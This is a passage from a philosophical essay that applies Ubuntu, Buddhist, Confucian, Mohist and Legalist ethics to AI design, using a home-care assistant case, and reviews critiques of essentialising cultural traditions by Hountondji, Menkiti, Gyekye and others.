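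Mutual dependence alone does little to support relational reasoning, since people also depend on oxygen and nobody bases an ethics on that. The argument rests mainly on cases like the letters. A follower of Kant would instead explain that case by saying the wife was entitled to decide who read her letters. So the dispute is partly about which explanation is better, even where everyone agrees on the verdict.

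### A person is a person through other persons

People usually sum up Ubuntu with a saying from the Nguni languages, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Metz (2011), in *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, explains that "person" is also a term of praise in southern African speech. One can be more or less of a person, and people may say that someone cold or hostile is not a person without doubting that he is human. Archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that to praise someone highly, people say that he or she has ubuntu. The saying therefore works as advice to become a better human being by living in community with others, though in English it sounds like a remark about survival.

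The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti expressed a related idea as "I am, because we are". According to *The Ubuntu Robot* (Coeckelbergh, 2022), Mbiti held that individuals learn who they are and what they owe only through other people, and that the community includes the dead as well as the living. Scholars dispute how far these ideas represent Africa as a whole.

### Metz's principle of right action

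Many South African lawyers and intellectuals distrust talk of Ubuntu because they find it too vague to decide a case, hostile to individual freedom, and suited to small pastoral societies that no longer exist. One commentator complained that its meaning in court "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, tries to answer these complaints by turning Ubuntu into a moral theory, a single principle describing what all right actions have in common. He says that he is constructing this principle, and that perhaps nobody held it before him. He compares this to the way South African lawyers still speak of "Roman-Dutch law", although they have long since adapted it.

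Metz finds two themes in southern African descriptions of community, identity and solidarity. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we", feel pride or shame in what the group does, and coordinate their actions towards shared ends. Solidarity means helping others for their own sake and sympathising with them. Workers and managers may identify with the same firm without caring about one another, and an anonymous donor may help a stranger without sharing any part of their life. Metz thinks a communal relationship needs both, and that together they amount to what English speakers would call friendship, or even love, in a broad sense.

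Under Metz's principle, an action is right if it honours such relationships and wrong if it fails to respect friendship or people's capacity for it. If the aim were instead to produce as much friendship as possible, a doctor could kill one healthy person and give her organs to three dying patients, provided more friendships survived. Metz rules this out by holding that people should be as friendly as they can and encourage friendliness in others, but without using very unfriendly means. The philosopher Anthony Oyowe has questioned whether the theory leaves individual rights secure. He points out that Metz had earlier called an action right just insofar as it "produces harmony and reduces discord", and later added the ban on unfriendly means because the pursuit of harmony might otherwise justify sacrificing people's freedom.

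Metz argues that every person is owed this respect, including unfriendly people, because dignity comes from the capacity for communal relationships, however little a person uses it. A prisoner in solitary confinement has no communal life but keeps his dignity, which is why the confinement can degrade him. Metz allows coercion only when it is necessary to counter comparable unfriendliness by the person coerced. A kidnapper therefore violates his victim's rights, but officials may quarantine someone who would infect others with a fatal disease and knowingly refuses to isolate herself.

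But someone who carries the disease and is too confused to understand that he should stay at home has not been unfriendly to anybody. Metz's principle therefore seems to forbid locking him in, however many people he would infect.

### Against machines that maximise utility

Metz applies African moral ideas to AI in a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He argues against the proposal to build utilitarian machines, which would count everyone's well-being equally. He treats machines as tools, so he asks what their designers ought to build.

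He offers four objections, each with a case:

- **Dignity.** A self-driving car carries two badly injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. A utilitarian car would do it, since one death is better than two. Metz says that the pedestrian's dignity forbids it.
- **Group rights.** Powerful foreign countries enslave a small African people to mine minerals, and enough foreigners benefit to outweigh the suffering. A utilitarian weapon would fight for the slavers.
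- **Family first.** A home robot can save either its owner's mother or a visitor. Metz thinks it should save the mother, even if the visitor is younger and healthier.
- **Self-sacrifice.** A mother sets her care robot to rescue her sick child before herself in a fire. If her own survival would do slightly more good, a strict utilitarian must forbid this.

Only some of these objections depend on relational reasoning. Metz grants that Kantians also accept human dignity and permit self-sacrifice, and he adapts his argument about dignity from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He leaves open whether his points about groups and families also count against Kant. The case of saving one's mother depends most clearly on relationships. In a talk reported by Wright (2021) in *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics*, Metz said that one should save one's mother because of the long communal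 tie with her, whereas a Kantian who sees two people of equal dignity would choose at random.

A utilitarian can reply that people are happier in a society where families look after their own, and so defend a general rule of putting family first. Metz sets this version of utilitarianism aside because it has had much less influence on AI. His argument is therefore mainly an objection to machines that calculate the best outcome in each case.

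In Metz's hospital example, a doctor who has known a patient for years assigns a robot to nurse him. Metz says it would be wrong to let the robot neglect this man whenever another doctor's patient has "marginally greater needs", but he does not say how much greater those needs must be before the robot should go to the other patient. A designer who rejects the welfare calculation still has to set that threshold.

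### What the other proposals would change

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) observes that writers on AI often present Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism. A designer who accepted this alternative would still want to know what to do differently, and the answers vary.

Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist, traces the harm done by AI to the Western belief that reason makes someone a person. On that view, people whom others judge less rational count for less, and a machine that reasons well starts to look like a person. In *From Rationality to Relationality*, summarised by Wright (2020), Mhlambi bases personhood on relationships instead. People become persons by serving their community, and they can lose and regain that standing depending on how their actions affect social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Mhlambi objects to predictive policing and to companies'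 surveillance of their users because both treat people as bundles of data cut off from their communities. Quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020), he says that building AI on relational principles would often be slow, because finding fairness and consensus takes time, and that builders would attend to the dignity of everyone affected.

The remedy seems better than the diagnosis. A police system that scores a young man by his friends' arrests is unfair because it rates him by his relationships, not because it cuts him off from his community. So a machine can use a great deal of information about relationships without respecting any of them. Saying that people can lose their personhood is also somewhat dangerous, because someone then has to decide who has lost it. Metz avoids this danger by attaching dignity to a capacity that people keep even when they behave badly.

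*The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) is about who shares in AI and who sets its rules. Cobalt from Congo goes into computer hardware, and African data help to train algorithms, but most ethical guidelines come from richer countries. These guidelines largely agree on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differ on what these principles mean and how to put them into practice. Gwagwa and colleagues would use Ubuntu to help interpret and apply them. For example, Western guidelines usually take respect for autonomy to mean leaving an individual to decide without pressure. Gwagwa and colleagues favour an African account in which the community helps a person use her knowledge of her relationships and circumstances to choose freely.

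Gwagwa and colleagues want Africans to say on what terms they wish to be included, and they want training data that represent people whom current databases miss. These changes would affect who sits on committees, what goes into datasets, and perhaps how a clinic asks for consent, but they would not give a machine a new way to decide. Much of the case for them rests on ordinary fairness, which someone who had never heard of Ubuntu could accept. Gwagwa and colleagues themselves say that Ubuntu's relational approach is not unique to Africa and that part of its benefit would be symbolic.

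The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh comes closer to describing a machine. He extends to robots Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities. A robot that serves coffee has to follow the local customs of coffee drinking, or people will think it has failed. He argues that designers in the West build social robots for individuals, such as a companion for someone lonely. An "Ubuntu robot" would have a role in a community and receive its goals from the group, "via individuals perhaps". It might be physically the same robot, but it would differ in who directs it, what it learns and how people use it.

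Coeckelbergh warns against treating Ubuntu as a fixed essence, and wants people from Ubuntu cultures to have a say in how designers interpret it. He thinks the West needs robots designed around Ubuntu more than Africa does, to help it question its own individualism. But he doesn't explain who speaks for the group when its members disagree, so a robot that obeyed the majority, or the most vocal member, would satisfy his description. Metz's principle could help here, because he thinks the ideal of friendly relationships should guide what majorities want, and denies that community means doing whatever most people want.

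### The father, the daughter and the neighbour

These ideas give a distinctive answer in the case of the old man who has stopped taking his tablets and asked his home-care assistant not to tell his daughter. Metz's principle rules out lying to the daughter, because a deceiver distances himself from the person he deceives. It also rules out hiding the tablet in the old man's yoghurt. Solidarity and identity may still conflict. If the drug prevents seizures, concern for the man's good favours telling his daughter, but doing so behind his back would replace a shared decision with one that other people made for him.

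So the assistant should first try to act with him. It could tell him that his daughter has asked, offer to help him explain about the cramps, and suggest they all talk to the doctor together. In Wright's account of Metz's talk, a typical expression of communal relationship is for everyone to sit together until they reach a solution.

A Confucian assistant might begin in much the same way, but it would differ over who belongs in the conversation. For a Confucian, a daughter who hasn't visited the old man in ten years is still his daughter and still has a duty to remonstrate with him. Metz reports that Africans traditionally gave priority to blood relations too, but that many now think people owe most to those with whom they have shared a life. On that view, a neighbour who has cooked for the old man every day since his wife died may have a better claim to know than the absent daughter.

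The two answers also differ about rank. On Metz's account, father and daughter have equal dignity because they have the same capacity, so neither outranks the other. A daughter who bullies her father is subordinating him when she should be cooperating with him. The assistant therefore has a reason to resist her that doesn't depend on whether the role of daughter is just.

The answer is less clear if the man is confused and might have a seizure tonight. Nobody can wait for consensus, and Metz allows very unfriendly treatment only as a response to unfriendliness, which the old man hasn't shown. Metz could reply that telling a loving daughter isn't very unfriendly. That seems right, but someone must then judge how unfriendly it is, which is much harder if the daughter would use the news to put him in a home.

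Coeckelbergh's proposal runs into a practical difficulty. If the family sets the assistant's goals, the family should decide what the assistant reports. But the assistant can't ask them whether to keep the old man's secret from them without giving it away. The family would have had to agree on this when they installed the assistant. Someone might argue that a family that thinks of itself as "we" has no secrets, but Mhlambi would not, because he counts the loss of privacy as an injury to human dignity.

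### Interdependence and suffering in Buddhist thought

Buddhists instead reach relational conclusions from the doctrine of dependent arising, according to which everything comes about through causes and conditions, and nothing has a separate, permanent nature. This includes the self, a changing process that people mistake for a fixed thing. They then crave what they think will satisfy or protect this self, and their craving leads to suffering.

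The aim of ending suffering gives the Buddhist doctrine of interdependence a moral direction. Interdependence alone would not tell anyone how to behave, since a torturer and his victim are interdependent too. Soraj Hongladarom, a Thai philosopher who published *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* in 2020, argues that an AI system is ethical only if it helps to reduce suffering, and that its makers must consider everyone it affects, not only its users. Someone who wanted to install face recognition in a railway station would have to show that it reduced suffering for passers-by as well as for the police. Hongladarom also argues that engineers cannot make a system technically excellent first and add ethics later, because a clever system that causes harm has failed as technology.

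This approach resembles a utilitarianism that counts only suffering, but the two can diverge because a Buddhist thinks that satisfying a desire may strengthen the craving behind it. Suppose the home-care assistant becomes such agreeable company that the old man stops wanting to see anyone else. A machine that maximises satisfied preferences would count this as a success, since he gets what he prefers every evening. A Buddhist would ask whether he had become more attached to the assistant and more afraid of losing it. She might also notice that his refusal of the tablets, his dread of being managed and his daughter's anxious questions reinforce one another, and look for a way to interrupt the cycle before deciding what to disclose.

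Peter Hershock, who directs an Asian studies programme at the East-West Center in Honolulu, places less weight on the individual device. The readings he chose for the panel discussion *Relational Philosophies and Ethical Diversity in the Intercultural Evolution of AI Ethics* (2023) include his distinction between tools and technologies. A tool is a particular thing, like a phone, that its owner can decide not to use. A technology is the whole pattern of relationships that grows up around such things, and people have no comparable right of exit from it. The old man can unplug his assistant, but he can't leave a society in which children have come to rely on machines to check on their parents. Hershock would therefore want designers to ask how a system affects people's attention and habits over many years, as well as whether it works safely today. He also recommends ethical diversity, in which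 several traditions contribute to a shared response, over a single global code. His approach gives regulators a good question but little help to a programmer who must decide what the assistant should say to the old man.

The two traditions understand relationships differently. For Metz, communal relationships hold between particular people, who can build, honour or betray them. For a Buddhist, everything is already interdependent, and people can only fail to notice it. The traditions also differ on moral status. Metz says that a driver who must hit either a cat or a person should hit the cat, because the person can love in ways the cat can't. A Buddhist might make the same choice, but would insist that the cat's suffering matters for the same reason as anyone else's.

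Metz also tries to avoid relying on any theory of what ultimately exists. Unlike some African thinkers, he therefore does not base dignity on a God-given life force. Buddhist ethics could hardly do without such a theory. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, doubts that Metz does without one either, because he derives people's moral status from a property they have, and that is already a metaphysical claim. If she is right, the two traditions differ less in method than Metz's presentation implies. They still differ about the self, because on Metz's principle people realise their true selves through friendship, while Buddhists deny that there is a true self.

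### Whether a machine can bear ubuntu

*Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa* (Naidoo, 2026), published in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, argues that attempts to "encode" ubuntu in AI misunderstand what a person is. Rennie Naidoo, an information systems scholar in Johannesburg, accepts that designers can build systems that support communities in ways compatible with ubuntu. But a chatbot cannot itself have ubuntu, because ubuntu requires people to recognise one another, share vulnerability and answer for what they do. In an article on the South African site Stuff, Naidoo writes that a chatbot can apologise but can't forgive anyone or carry a moral burden. People who get used to a companion that is always polite and easy to reset may come to expect relationships to take no effort.

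Other authors base a similar conclusion on the life force, which Metz leaves out. According to Frank-Siegel's (2022) summary of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Ubuntu*, Dorine van Norren holds that AI lacks *ntu*, the life force, as well as feeling and the capacity to grow morally. Naidoo's version should persuade more people, because they don't have to believe in a life force to see that the assistant has nothing to lose if the old man dies.

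The objection does not undermine Metz's argument, since he never assumed the machine was more than a tool. It even strengthens his case in one respect. A company that designs an assistant to sound hurt when the old man wants to end a conversation is deceiving him, and on Metz's principle the company is the one acting wrongly. Gwagwa and colleagues can also accept Naidoo's conclusion without changing their position, because they want Ubuntu to guide people and institutions.

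Mhlambi's proposal is more vulnerable to Naidoo's objection. In Wright's summary, an AI system might gain or lose personhood depending on how it serves its community, but Naidoo would deny that it could gain personhood at all. Mhlambi's recommendations about consensus and dignity would still stand, since they concern the people who build AI. Coeckelbergh calls his robot "a member of the group", which Naidoo rejects. Coeckelbergh could say instead that the robot serves a function in the group, as a village well does, and keep nearly everything else, but he would lose the suggestion that a robot grows into a community as a child does.

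Some authors who draw on Ubuntu disagree with Naidoo more directly. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots, Untapped Insights from Africa*, Jecker and colleagues (2022) argue that an Ubuntu ethic gives moral standing to Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, because of her relational qualities and concern for others. The paper *Should we communicate with the dead to assuage our grief* defends griefbots, programs that imitate someone who has died, by arguing that bereaved people can have meaningful relationships with them.

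These arguments don't refute Naidoo. Having moral standing means being owed consideration, which is different from having ubuntu. Metz himself thinks that a being who cannot love may have moral standing because others can love it. Klara is also a convenient example, since Ishiguro shows readers her thoughts and nobody has such access to a chatbot. Mbiti's "we" gives a better reason to doubt Naidoo's criteria. It includes ancestors, who can no longer fall ill or lose their savings, so shared vulnerability can't be a condition of belonging in every form of the tradition. Naidoo could answer that the ancestors, unlike any chatbot, once lived among their descendants and were answerable to them.

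Naidoo also worries about "relational apartheid", in which richer people get human attention while poorer people get machines. This worry would remain even if a machine could have ubuntu. Naidoo presents it as a risk and does not measure how far it has happened. The claim that chatbots make people less satisfied with human company also needs evidence from chatbot users. An assistant may be better than nothing for a family that could never afford a nurse, and Naidoo agrees that such tools can help where professionals are scarce. Naidoo advises presenting them plainly as tools and using them to support human carers. The old man's assistant, for example, could arrange for a district nurse to visit rather than try to become his confidant.

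## The critics: traditions are plural, disputed and changing

Metz, Mhlambi and Naidoo all draw on Ubuntu, yet they disagree about what makes someone a person. Critics of essentialising think such disagreement is normal in any tradition, and that authors who write "Ubuntu teaches" or "Chinese thought prefers" tend to hide it. Their best arguments predate AI ethics and come from African philosophers, who developed them from the 1960s onwards against missionaries, anthropologists and some of their own colleagues.

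### Hountondji's attack on ethnophilosophy

In 1945 the Belgian missionary Placide Tempels published *Bantu Philosophy*, based on his work among the Luba of the Congo. He claimed that everyone who speaks a Bantu language shares an implicit theory that to exist is to be a force. In this theory, God ranks highest, followed by the founders of the clans, the other dead in order of seniority, the living, and finally animals, plants and minerals. Tempels thought that Bantu people could not state this system themselves, so a European would have to state it for them. They would then recognise themselves in his account.

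Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, called this kind of work ethnophilosophy, the practice of presenting a people's collective beliefs as one shared philosophy. His main objection, in *On 'African Philosophy'* (Hountondji, 1983), concerns evidence. Alexis Kagame, a Rwandan priest, had tried to check Tempels's work by analysing the grammar of his own language, Kinyarwanda. Kagame also believed in a collective Bantu philosophy, but he rejected Tempels's central thesis that the Bantu idea of being is dynamic and the European one static. He found both aspects in both cultures, with only "a slight nuance" between them.

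Tempels and Kagame inferred their philosophy from proverbs, customs and grammar that nobody had offered as philosophy. Readers therefore cannot judge between them by consulting the texts, as they could if two scholars disagreed about Hegel or Confucius. In *African Philosophy, Myth and Reality*, Hountondji concludes that the "Bantu philosophy" of Tempels is Tempels's own, that Kagame's philosophy is likewise his own, and that the supposed tradition is a "smokescreen" behind which each advances his views.

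Hountondji traces the practice to a "myth of primitive unanimity", the assumption that in non-Western societies everybody agrees with everybody else. People who speak of "nineteenth-century philosophy" in Europe expect the philosophers to disagree. Hountondji wanted the word "philosophy" to mean the same in Africa, so he defined African philosophy as the texts that Africans have written and themselves described as philosophical. This definition includes Kagame's book, despite its mistakes, and the work of John Mbiti, whose "I am, because we are" now appears in papers on AI. Hountondji mocked Mbiti for claiming that "the African" ignores the future and hardly knows the present.

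Hountondji also held that philosophy requires writing. El Nabolsy (2025), in *Paulin Jidenu Hountondji, 1942–2024*, connects this with Edmund Husserl's ideal of philosophy as a rigorous science, with explicit premises and conclusions. The requirement seems too strict, since people can argue well about what a son owes his father without writing anything down. But a critic can drop the requirement and keep the objection about evidence. Arguments among elders are a further reason to doubt that everyone in the village agrees.

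This objection applies more strongly to some authors who recommend traditions to AI designers than to others. Anyone can check D'Ambrosio's reading of the *Analects* against the text. Metz presents his principle as his own construction, so he doesn't rely on a tradition's authority. An author who reports what Africans believe about persons with only a proverb as evidence is open to much the same criticism as Tempels.

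### Menkiti and Gyekye on community and the person

African philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether community makes the person, the belief that outsiders most often credit to Africans. In a 1984 essay, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti wrote that it is "the community which defines the person as person", and denied that any fixed quality such as reason, will or memory could do so (quoted by Ansah and Mensah in *Gyekye's Moderate Communitarianism*). Horsthemke (2018) explains in *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* that, for Menkiti, people acquire personhood gradually, as they grow older and mature morally. Adeate adds that Menkiti put duties to the community before rights.

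The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye called this view radical and proposed a moderate alternative. He argued that people don't have to earn personhood and that the community only partly forms them, so they can judge its demands for themselves and hold rights against it. His earlier work on individuality and communal life covered the thought of one people, the Akan, rather than that of Africa as a whole.

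Matolino (2009), in *Radicals versus Moderates*, criticised Gyekye's division between radical and moderate communitarians. Matolino has also proposed a further position, "limited communitarianism", which Mbatha (2024) discusses.

In the case of the home-care assistant, a designer who followed Menkiti would probably rank the old man's wish to keep his tablets secret below his duties to the family who look after him. One who followed Gyekye would give the old man's own judgement weight from the start, because on Gyekye's view his right to decide does not come from his family. An instruction to "use the African idea of the person" therefore does not settle which view the designer should follow. The disagreement between Menkiti and Gyekye refutes the claim of uniformity, although both think people need a community in order to flourish.

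### Mohists and Legalists against the picture of Chinese thought

Two of the classical Chinese schools are a poor fit for the idea that Chinese philosophers avoid general rules and reason from particulars, a conclusion readers might draw from D'Ambrosio.

The Mohists followed Mozi, who lived at roughly the same time as Confucius. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they tested a belief by three standards, or *fa*: whether acting on it does good, whether it agrees with what the ancient sage-kings did, and whether the eyes and ears of ordinary people support it. Usefulness seems to be the most basic of these. For example, the Mohists admitted that ghosts might not exist, but still recommended sacrifices to them because the ceremonies benefit the living. They admired the sage-kings, apparently because the kings' actions had good results. Mozi said that he used the will of Heaven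 as a wheelwright uses a compass or a carpenter a square, to apply one standard to every piece of work. The ethics that results is consequentialist.

Scholars disagree about how impartial the Mohists were. The Mohists taught *jian ai*, or inclusive care, which meant caring for others "as" one cares for oneself, but the Chinese wording can mean "equally" or just "similarly". They also counted good relations between fathers and sons among the benefits of inclusive care, and in practice they may have asked little more of ordinary people than Confucians did. The Mohists are therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that Chinese thinkers avoided general standards, but a weaker one to the claim that Chinese thinkers all put family first.

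The Legalists provide a different counterexample. Confucius had said that edicts and punishments keep people out of trouble but give them no sense of shame. Han Fei, the best-known Legalist, replied in the third century BCE that most people care too much about their material interests for shame to guide them. He also thought that most rulers are mediocre, so a state has to work tolerably whoever is in charge. He recommended published laws, rewards and punishments, and he wanted officials punished for doing more than their assigned duties as well as for doing less.

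A manufacturer supplying thousands of home-care assistants to households might find Han Fei more useful than Confucius. Under Han Fei's principles, the assistant would follow a written privacy rule that an inspector could check. If it rang the district nurse on its own initiative, it would be at fault even if the call helped. A designer can therefore find an argument for top-down machines in a Chinese classic. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that the word "Legalist" covers thinkers with fairly diverse ideas, and that *fa* can mean models or methods as well as law.

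Confucians also disagree about how to reason. Zhu Xi, in the twelfth century, and Wang Yangming, about three hundred years later, both hoped that a cultivated person would perceive a situation and respond rightly without deliberating. Dai Zhen argued against Zhu that even a wholehearted person may need to deliberate, and should imagine how an action would affect others. An engineer who asked Confucians whether a machine should respond directly or work through the consequences first would therefore get conflicting advice.

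Confucianism's dominance over Mohism doesn't show that Chinese people have always reasoned from context. It became dominant through particular events, such as the decision to base the civil-service examinations on a canon that Zhu Xi had assembled, which candidates then had to study.

### Change and "The end of ubuntu"

To explain how everyone in Rwanda had come to share one philosophy, Kagame supposed that wise "initiators" had taught it when they founded the country's institutions. Hountondji replied that if the philosophy is built into the grammar of the language, the initiators cannot have introduced it, since they would have needed that language to teach it. If they did teach it at some particular time, he argued, it belongs to one period of history and later generations can abandon it. Kagame's own book supports the second possibility, because it describes how missionaries had changed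 the vocabulary and even the grammar of Kinyarwanda.

Historians can also date changes in Confucian ideas. *Junzi* first meant a prince's son, but the *Analects* uses it for a person of noble character from any background. Bruce and Taeko Brooks think the *Analects* was written in layers over time. On their theory, which other scholars dispute, only part of one of its books comes close to what the historical Confucius said. They attribute the passages that make ritual the key to virtue to a later movement led by his descendants. An engineer who trains a machine on "the example of Confucius" may be training it on the work of several authors with different aims.

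Ubuntu has also changed. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, reports that its meaning varied among the societies of southern Africa, and that the now familiar description, that a person is a person through others, emerged only in the early 1990s. South Africa's 1993 interim constitution mentioned Ubuntu, but the present one does not.

In "The end of ubuntu" (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that South Africans should stop appealing to ubuntu. They thought political elites promoted it for their own purposes and used it to narrow debate about how to live. They also argued that it belonged to a way of life that "industrialisation and modernity" (quoted in Yilma) have displaced. Metz replied in "Just the beginning for ubuntu" (2014) that neither point discredits ubuntu as an ethical theory, and that serious study and political use of it were only beginning.

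Metz seems right about the elites, since politicians have misused almost every moral idea, including human rights. The argument from modernity is harder to judge. If ubuntu requires a small village in which everyone knows everyone, it cannot guide people in Johannesburg. But Matolino and Kwindingwi then have to assume that ubuntu can't change along with the people who use it, which itself treats the tradition as fixed. Their argument would be stronger if they said that the revised version has too little in common with the old one to share its authority. Metz could accept much of that, since he doesn't justify his principle by its age.

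Yilma makes a similar mistake when he counts the "protean nature" of Ubuntu against its use in AI ethics. Ubuntu's changes show that it isn't timeless, but they don't make the current version useless. His better objection is that Ubuntu is too vague. He says a developer who reads that persons depend on other persons still doesn't know what to build, and that descriptions such as "solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus" don't help much. This objection applies well to the writers he discusses, but he doesn't consider Metz's principle of right action, which is specific enough to forbid particular acts.

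### An equally imaginary West

Tempels's account of a dynamic African philosophy depended on a contrast with a static European one, which Hountondji called "equally imaginary". He noted that Kagame had likewise reduced the long and varied history of European philosophy to Aristotle as the medieval schoolmen taught him. Neither account can accommodate Hegel or Heraclitus, who is famous for thinking that everything flows.

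Writers on AI ethics do the same when they let one school or document stand for the West. D'Ambrosio treats Socrates' search for a definition as typical of a whole tradition. Yilma takes the AI guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as the archetype of "western" AI ethics, although Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Mexico are members. Yilma himself reports that Egypt boasts of being the first Arab or African country to adhere to the guidelines. He also describes Western ethics as rights-based and Ubuntu as more concerned with duties. But Kant's ethics is largely about duties, and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, called natural rights nonsense.

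A false picture of the West also distorts what authors say about other traditions. Yilma defines African ethical perspectives as indigenous values "unique to communities in the continent". He then doubts that solidarity or consensus qualifies, and points out that people elsewhere also demand freedom from domination and discrimination. By this definition, a value is not African if people outside Africa share it. Yilma wants an African AI ethics with room for diversity inside Africa, but he still separates the continent's values from everyone else's.

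Traditions have always influenced one another across such boundaries. Chan Buddhism (Zen in Japanese) grew out of contact between Indian Buddhism and Chinese thought, especially Daoism. The Confucians who revived their tradition after Buddhism reached China adopted some Buddhist ideas. The debate about African personhood also has sources outside Africa, according to *The Menkiti-Gyekye conversation*, which criticises Menkiti for adopting a dichotomy from modern philosophy and asks whether Gyekye escaped it.

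Hountondji thought ethnophilosophers exaggerated differences because they were writing for Europeans, and someone who wants recognition from outsiders will stress whatever sets him apart. El Nabolsy considers this "extraversion" perhaps the most important of Hountondji's criticisms, since Hountondji thought the other faults followed from it. The same incentive may affect AI ethics. When an international journal or company asks what Africa can add, an author has a reason to leave out what Africans share with others.

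### Culture as the cause of what people think

Tempels wrote of each Bantu speaker that a hidden theory of forces "dominates all his behaviour". He also thought that Bantu people wanted white people's respect more than better material conditions, a cultural explanation that obscured an economic one. The Martinican poet Aimé Césaire noticed that this view suited the colonial government, which could offer respect instead of decent wages, housing and food.

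African rulers could use the same device. Hountondji was teaching in Zaire when its president, Mobutu, launched a campaign for cultural "authenticity" in 1971. According to El Nabolsy, Mobutu posed as anti-Western while supporting American interventions in Angola and trading with apartheid South Africa. Hountondji concluded that talk of cultural difference is compatible with political and economic dependence.

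In a recent example from bioethics, Shozi and Thaldar claimed that participants in a South African public consultation on editing the genes of future children had naturally drawn on Ubuntu values. The University of Cape Town's *Ethics Washing* (2024) cites an objection by Nyamnjoh and Ewuoso, who say that this confuses where people live with how they think. Someone in Durban may want poor families to have equal access to a treatment because she is a socialist, a Methodist or poor herself. Researchers could test the claim by asking participants for their reasons and comparing their answers with those of people elsewhere. The popular claim that Japanese people accept robots because of Shinto needs a similar test.

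Yilma's survey of AI policy provides some indirect evidence against the idea that Ubuntu shapes what Africans in general think about technology. If it did, one might expect to find it in their governments' plans. Yilma examined the five national AI strategies that African countries had published in English, those of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contained anything close to Ubuntu. It listed concepts including people, the planet, peace and solidarity, but did not use the word. Ghana and Rwanda left Ubuntu out, although other scholars report that people there hold such values. The African Union's 2024 strategy calls for future guidelines to "respect" values such as Ubuntu but doesn't explain how.

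This evidence counts against the claim that Ubuntu drives African policy. It is weaker evidence about ordinary people, because government ministries led most of the drafting and borrowed from foreign models. Yilma also cites attacks on African migrants in South Africa as a sign that Ubuntu's ideals have little influence there. These attacks may show that many people ignore the ideals, but not that the ideals are mistaken.

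### Ubuntu as ethics washing and as a buzzword

*Ethics Washing* also accuses Shozi and Thaldar of using moral language to make an existing agenda look respectable, which it calls ethics washing. They argue that everyone should have equal access to heritable gene editing, and they appeal to an Ubuntu idea of community that includes future generations. The article points out that the philosopher Phila Msimang starts from the same tradition but stresses the duty to be a good ancestor, which gives people a reason not to impose risky technology on their descendants. If Ubuntu can support opposite advice, readers need to know how each side reached its conclusion.

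The article lists AI ethics among the fields where authors use Ubuntu in this way, but analyses no example. Afrika Techno Policy describes the pattern in more detail. An author lists familiar problems with AI, such as bias and lost privacy, introduces Ubuntu as a remedy, and praises care and solidarity, but the analysis doesn't change. One can test such a paper by deleting the word "Ubuntu" and checking whether any recommendation disappears. Much of what Gwagwa and colleagues propose would remain.

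Some papers do better. Afrika Techno Policy gives the example of privacy, which designers usually treat as a person's control over their own data. But data about one person are often also about others. The old man's log, for instance, records when his daughter visits and what she says to him, so his consent alone isn't enough to decide who may read it. Some authors therefore propose shared oversight, or a common pool of data that a community governs. Here relational ideas change the recommendation, though Afrika Techno Policy notes that feminist ethics can support the same change. It also commends work that revises Ubuntu from a feminist standpoint.

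In the abstract of his October 2025 seminar talk, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, objects that debates often reduce Africa's contributions to "a singular invocation of Ubuntu". He says this may give African ideas some legitimacy but can become tokenism. He proposes keeping Ubuntu and using it to question who holds power over AI.

International documents can simplify traditions just as crudely. One expert who helped to draft UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics says that a passage about living in interconnected societies was added to include Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. The passage represents all three in a few lines about harmony, although they differ on the self, the community and the dead.

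### What defenders can reply

Defenders can first point out that comparing traditions requires generalising. The Stanford Encyclopedia does this carefully, reporting that classical Chinese texts move between theory and everyday experience more often than much Western philosophy does, but also contain important theoretical work. It also describes a widespread tendency to treat the particular situation as the final ground of judgement without necessarily dismissing general rules. In a passage Yilma quotes, Metz defines African ethics by features that have long recurred in "many Sub-Saharan societies" and have tended not to recur elsewhere. These claims describe tendencies, so individual exceptions such as Han Fei or a single dissenting Ghanaian do not refute them.

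This reply answers the objection to uniformity, since a tendency allows exceptions, and the objection to closed boundaries, since a theme can be common in one place without being absent from others. It doesn't show that the tendency is permanent, which would require dated evidence, or that a tendency in books causes anyone's behaviour. The more careful claim is also less useful to someone who recommends Chinese or African thought as an alternative to the West. If Western philosophers also reason from context, only less often, a designer may be able to find what she needs in their work.

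A second defence is political. In the 1980s the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak described a "strategic" use of essentialism, in which members of a group present themselves as one for a definite political purpose, though they know how much they differ. People speaking for a marginalised tradition may need to simplify it in this way. An African delegate with five minutes at an international meeting on AI can't explain Menkiti, Gyekye and Matolino, and if she gives no clear position, the meeting will probably adopt somebody else's draft. According to a summary of *Sur la philosophie africaine*, Hountondji himself recognised that the idea of a collective African philosophy once helped intellectuals to resist colonial rule. It was an ambiguous answer, however, because they had built it on the work of European ethnologists, and its role changed after independence.

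Defenders of strategic essentialism concede that a tradition is neither uniform nor closed, but argue that its members may sometimes speak as if it were both. Their argument therefore doesn't show that any of the four claims is true. It can justify a slogan that a group chooses for itself and can later withdraw, but not a company printing "Ubuntu" on its packaging or a president using authenticity to silence opponents. Spivak later became unhappy that people used her phrase as a general licence. The strategy is especially risky in engineering, because a programmer who receives the delegate's slogan as a specification may implement it literally, without knowing, as she does, that it is a simplification.

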